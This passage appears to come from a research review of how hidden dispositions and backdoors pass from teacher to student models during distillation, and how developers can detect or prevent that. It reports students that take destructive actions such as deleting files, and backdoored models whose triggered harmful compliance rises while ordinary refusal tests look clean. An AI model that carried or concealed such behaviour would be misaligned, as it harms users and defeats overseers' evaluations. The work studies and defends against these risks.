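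If a disposition doesn't depend on a trigger, the developer can compare two teachers instead of two prompts. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it meet a business goal, and another version to avoid such harm. Separate students then trained on each version's correct answers to science and reasoning questions. On ManagerBench, which presents conflicts between a goal and human safety, students of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the safe option more often than students of the other teacher, by 28 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 student and 23 for a student from IBM's Granite family.

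Tang and Yen then excluded the divergence tokens from the loss. These tokens, where the two teachers' predictions differed, were only about 2% of the text. The gaps shrank to 20 and 10 points, with no significant change in accuracy. Excluding the same number of random positions did not consistently shrink the gaps. The training was off-policy. The second teacher also had the opposite disposition, so a developer using this method would have to know which disposition to worry about.

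*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that penalising the student's drift towards a trait suppressed transfer and preserved performance on the intended task. This method too targets a particular trait, and the experiments used ordinary fine-tuning.

### What to check in a teacher

Testing how often a teacher refuses harmful requests takes little work, but it can give false reassurance. Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher complied with 5.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard refusal test, and their harm-avoiding teacher complied with 5.0%. On ManagerBench, the first avoided harm 25% of the time and the second 56%. The difference carried over to students when the teachers scored only the tokens that the students wrote in answer to 6,943 knowledge questions. A Qwen2.5 student avoided harm 28% of the time with the first teacher and 36% with the second, and a Granite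 student 33% and 43%.

A backdoored teacher can look better than a clean model to a developer who compares only their refusals. One of Luo and colleagues' teachers complied with only 4% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, while the clean student it later taught complied with 33%.

Examining the teacher's training data is slower but can reveal more. The bear experiments showed that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also reports that transfer fell steadily as statements about bears were removed from more of the teacher's documents, and was negligible when none were left. The researchers conclude that predicting what a teacher will pass on requires looking at its training data as well as its behaviour. Many open-weight models come without their training data, so a developer may not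 have this option.

Another option is a trial run with a small student, but the result may not hold for other students. In the same work, some pretraining checkpoints were effective teachers but weak students, and others were the reverse. A preference that barely transfers to one student may therefore transfer easily to another.

### Learning from a safe teacher

The most direct remedy is to use a teacher that doesn't have the hazard. On-policy distillation can then make a student safer. Askin and colleagues took students they had already misaligned and distilled them from an aligned teacher, without screening any of the text. The students' rate of misaligned answers fell almost to that of the original model. Misaligned teachers had only partly misaligned their students, and Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training makes them easier to realign.

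Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested whether such safety lasts. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages in its pretraining text as safer articles and refusals. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a similar model with ordinary pretraining. It wrote its own continuations of safety-related prompts, and the loss was reverse KL on its most likely tokens, plus ordinary training on instructions. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished models on school arithmetic, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The first two columns of figures give the average rate of compliance with harmful requests:

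| Model | Before arithmetic training | After | Accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student of a teacher with ordinary pretraining, on-policy | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Student of SafeLM, off-policy | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student of SafeLM, on-policy | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

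All the students looked safe before the arithmetic training, but only the one that learned on-policy from SafeLM stayed fairly safe afterwards. It also avoided the teacher's poor general performance. The off-policy student trained with forward KL, so the difference between the last two rows may not come entirely from who wrote the text.

The benefit was smaller for Llama-3-8B, a student from another family. It complied with 11.9% of harmful requests after the arithmetic training, compared with 16.7% for a version with ordinary safety training. For the SmolLM2 student, the benefit disappeared when at least a fifth of the later training data was harmful.

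The same team used one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* to teach a student that already had hazardous biological knowledge. After distillation on text about the hazardous subject, the student scored 31.3% on questions about it, where guessing would give about 25%. Further training on arithmetic raised this only to 32.0%. An alternative method, which removes knowledge by disrupting the model's internal representation of a subject, gave a lower initial score of 28.1%, but this rose to 36.3%. The distilled student did worse on general tests, averaging 51.4% compared with 56.9%.

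This result seems to conflict with the Thinking Machines experiment, in which a student kept its knowledge of company documents while learning from a teacher that had never seen them. The results probably differ because Thinking Machines used general chat prompts, while Shang and colleagues prompted the student with the material it was supposed to forget. A clean teacher probably can't remove knowledge that the student never uses during training.

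### Comparing the student with a control

A hazard test alone doesn't show how much of the result comes from the teacher. The best comparison is a control student with a clean teacher, as in the bear experiments. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, show why the untrained student is a poor substitute. They gave a teacher a habit of deleting files and accounts, collected its plans for unrelated tasks, removed every plan that mentioned deletion, and trained students on the rest. They then tested the students on 100 tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where deletion and milder actions were both reasonable.

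| Model | First action destructive, single plan | First action destructive, when free to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Control, teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Control, teacher trained to use reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% |

Even the first control looks more dangerous than the untrained student when judged on a single plan, because it had learned only to write short plans that commit to an action at once. When the models could look at a file before acting, both controls were nearly as careful as the untrained student, and the deleting teacher's student was less careful than either. The second control is more useful because its teacher learned from the same tasks in the same format as the deleting teacher, with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one.

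One student and one control may not be enough. Three repeats of the main experiment, which differed only in random seed, produced students that chose a destructive action first 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time. A developer who trained only the second would have underestimated the problem. These students trained on the teacher's text, so on-policy runs may vary less, but a developer would have to repeat them to find out. For a large model, each repeat and each control costs about as much as the original run, so a developer may have to run them at a smaller scale.

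The control should also end up with the same prompts. Dang and colleagues found that their keyword filter removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the controls', which left the students with different mixtures of tasks. They suspect this difference may carry some of the signal. In on-policy training, a text screen could cause a similar imbalance by rejecting more rollouts from one student than from the other. Discarding the same prompts from both runs would prevent this.

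### What tests of the finished student miss

Tests should leave the student room to misbehave. Dang and colleagues' student scored about as well as the untrained model on general tests, and it usually obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion. Its habit of deleting showed mainly when the instructions left the choice open. Askin and colleagues found more misaligned answers to prompts that allowed a coherent bad answer, such as open questions about money, than to prompts that left little room for one. They also found that misalignment spread more readily to new subjects than to new kinds of task. After using a teacher that might give bad medical advice, a developer should therefore ask the student for advice on many subjects, not only medicine.

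Standard refusal tests can be misleading. In one of Luo and colleagues' runs, distillation cut a student's compliance with ordinary harmful requests from 33% to 4%, while its compliance with triggered requests rose from 33% to 74%. Anyone testing only without the trigger would have concluded that the training had worked very well. In Tang and Yen's off-policy experiments, refusal tests showed no consistent difference between students of harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers, but ManagerBench did show one.

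More safety training afterwards helps, but it may not remove the difference. Tang and Yen trained some of these students to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. This raised harm avoidance from 31% to 39% in the Qwen2.5 student of the harm-accepting teacher, and from 46% to 52% in a student of the unmodified teacher. Fine-tuning the students on safe answers instead lowered harm avoidance to below 8% in every case.

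Some checks can be run without knowing which hidden trait to look for. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, used on-policy distillation to give students a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta, and stopped training while the students still rarely mentioned either in response to unrelated prompts. To find the preference, they froze a copy of the original model and trained a small attachment, called a cartridge, to make the copy imitate the suspect student on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The cartridge has about 4 million parameters, compared with the model's 3 billion, so it can't copy everything that distillation changed. It tends to pick up the most consistent change and exaggerate it.

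An automated auditor called Petri then questioned the models in 30 sessions. Petri identified the owl preference in 37% of sessions with the suspect student and 70% with the cartridge. For Fanta, the figures were 33% and 100%. A full-sized copy of the suspect did much worse than the cartridge, presumably because it also learned to hide the preference. On a different model, Qwen3-4B, the cartridge raised detection from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

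The method requires the original model and the suspect model's output probabilities, and a developer who has just distilled a student has both. But Talaei and colleagues think the method worked partly because the preferences in these experiments came from a teacher with extra text in its prompt, and a cartridge works much like such text. They expect the method may work less well for backdoors, whose effects may not form a single consistent change.

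*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) has one teacher generate several datasets, fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on each, and compares the resulting parameter changes to discover inherited traits. That setting is off-policy, but a developer could try an on-policy version by distilling several students on different prompts. If none of the prompts contained the trigger for a backdoor, the students would probably not inherit the backdoor, so comparing them would not reveal it.
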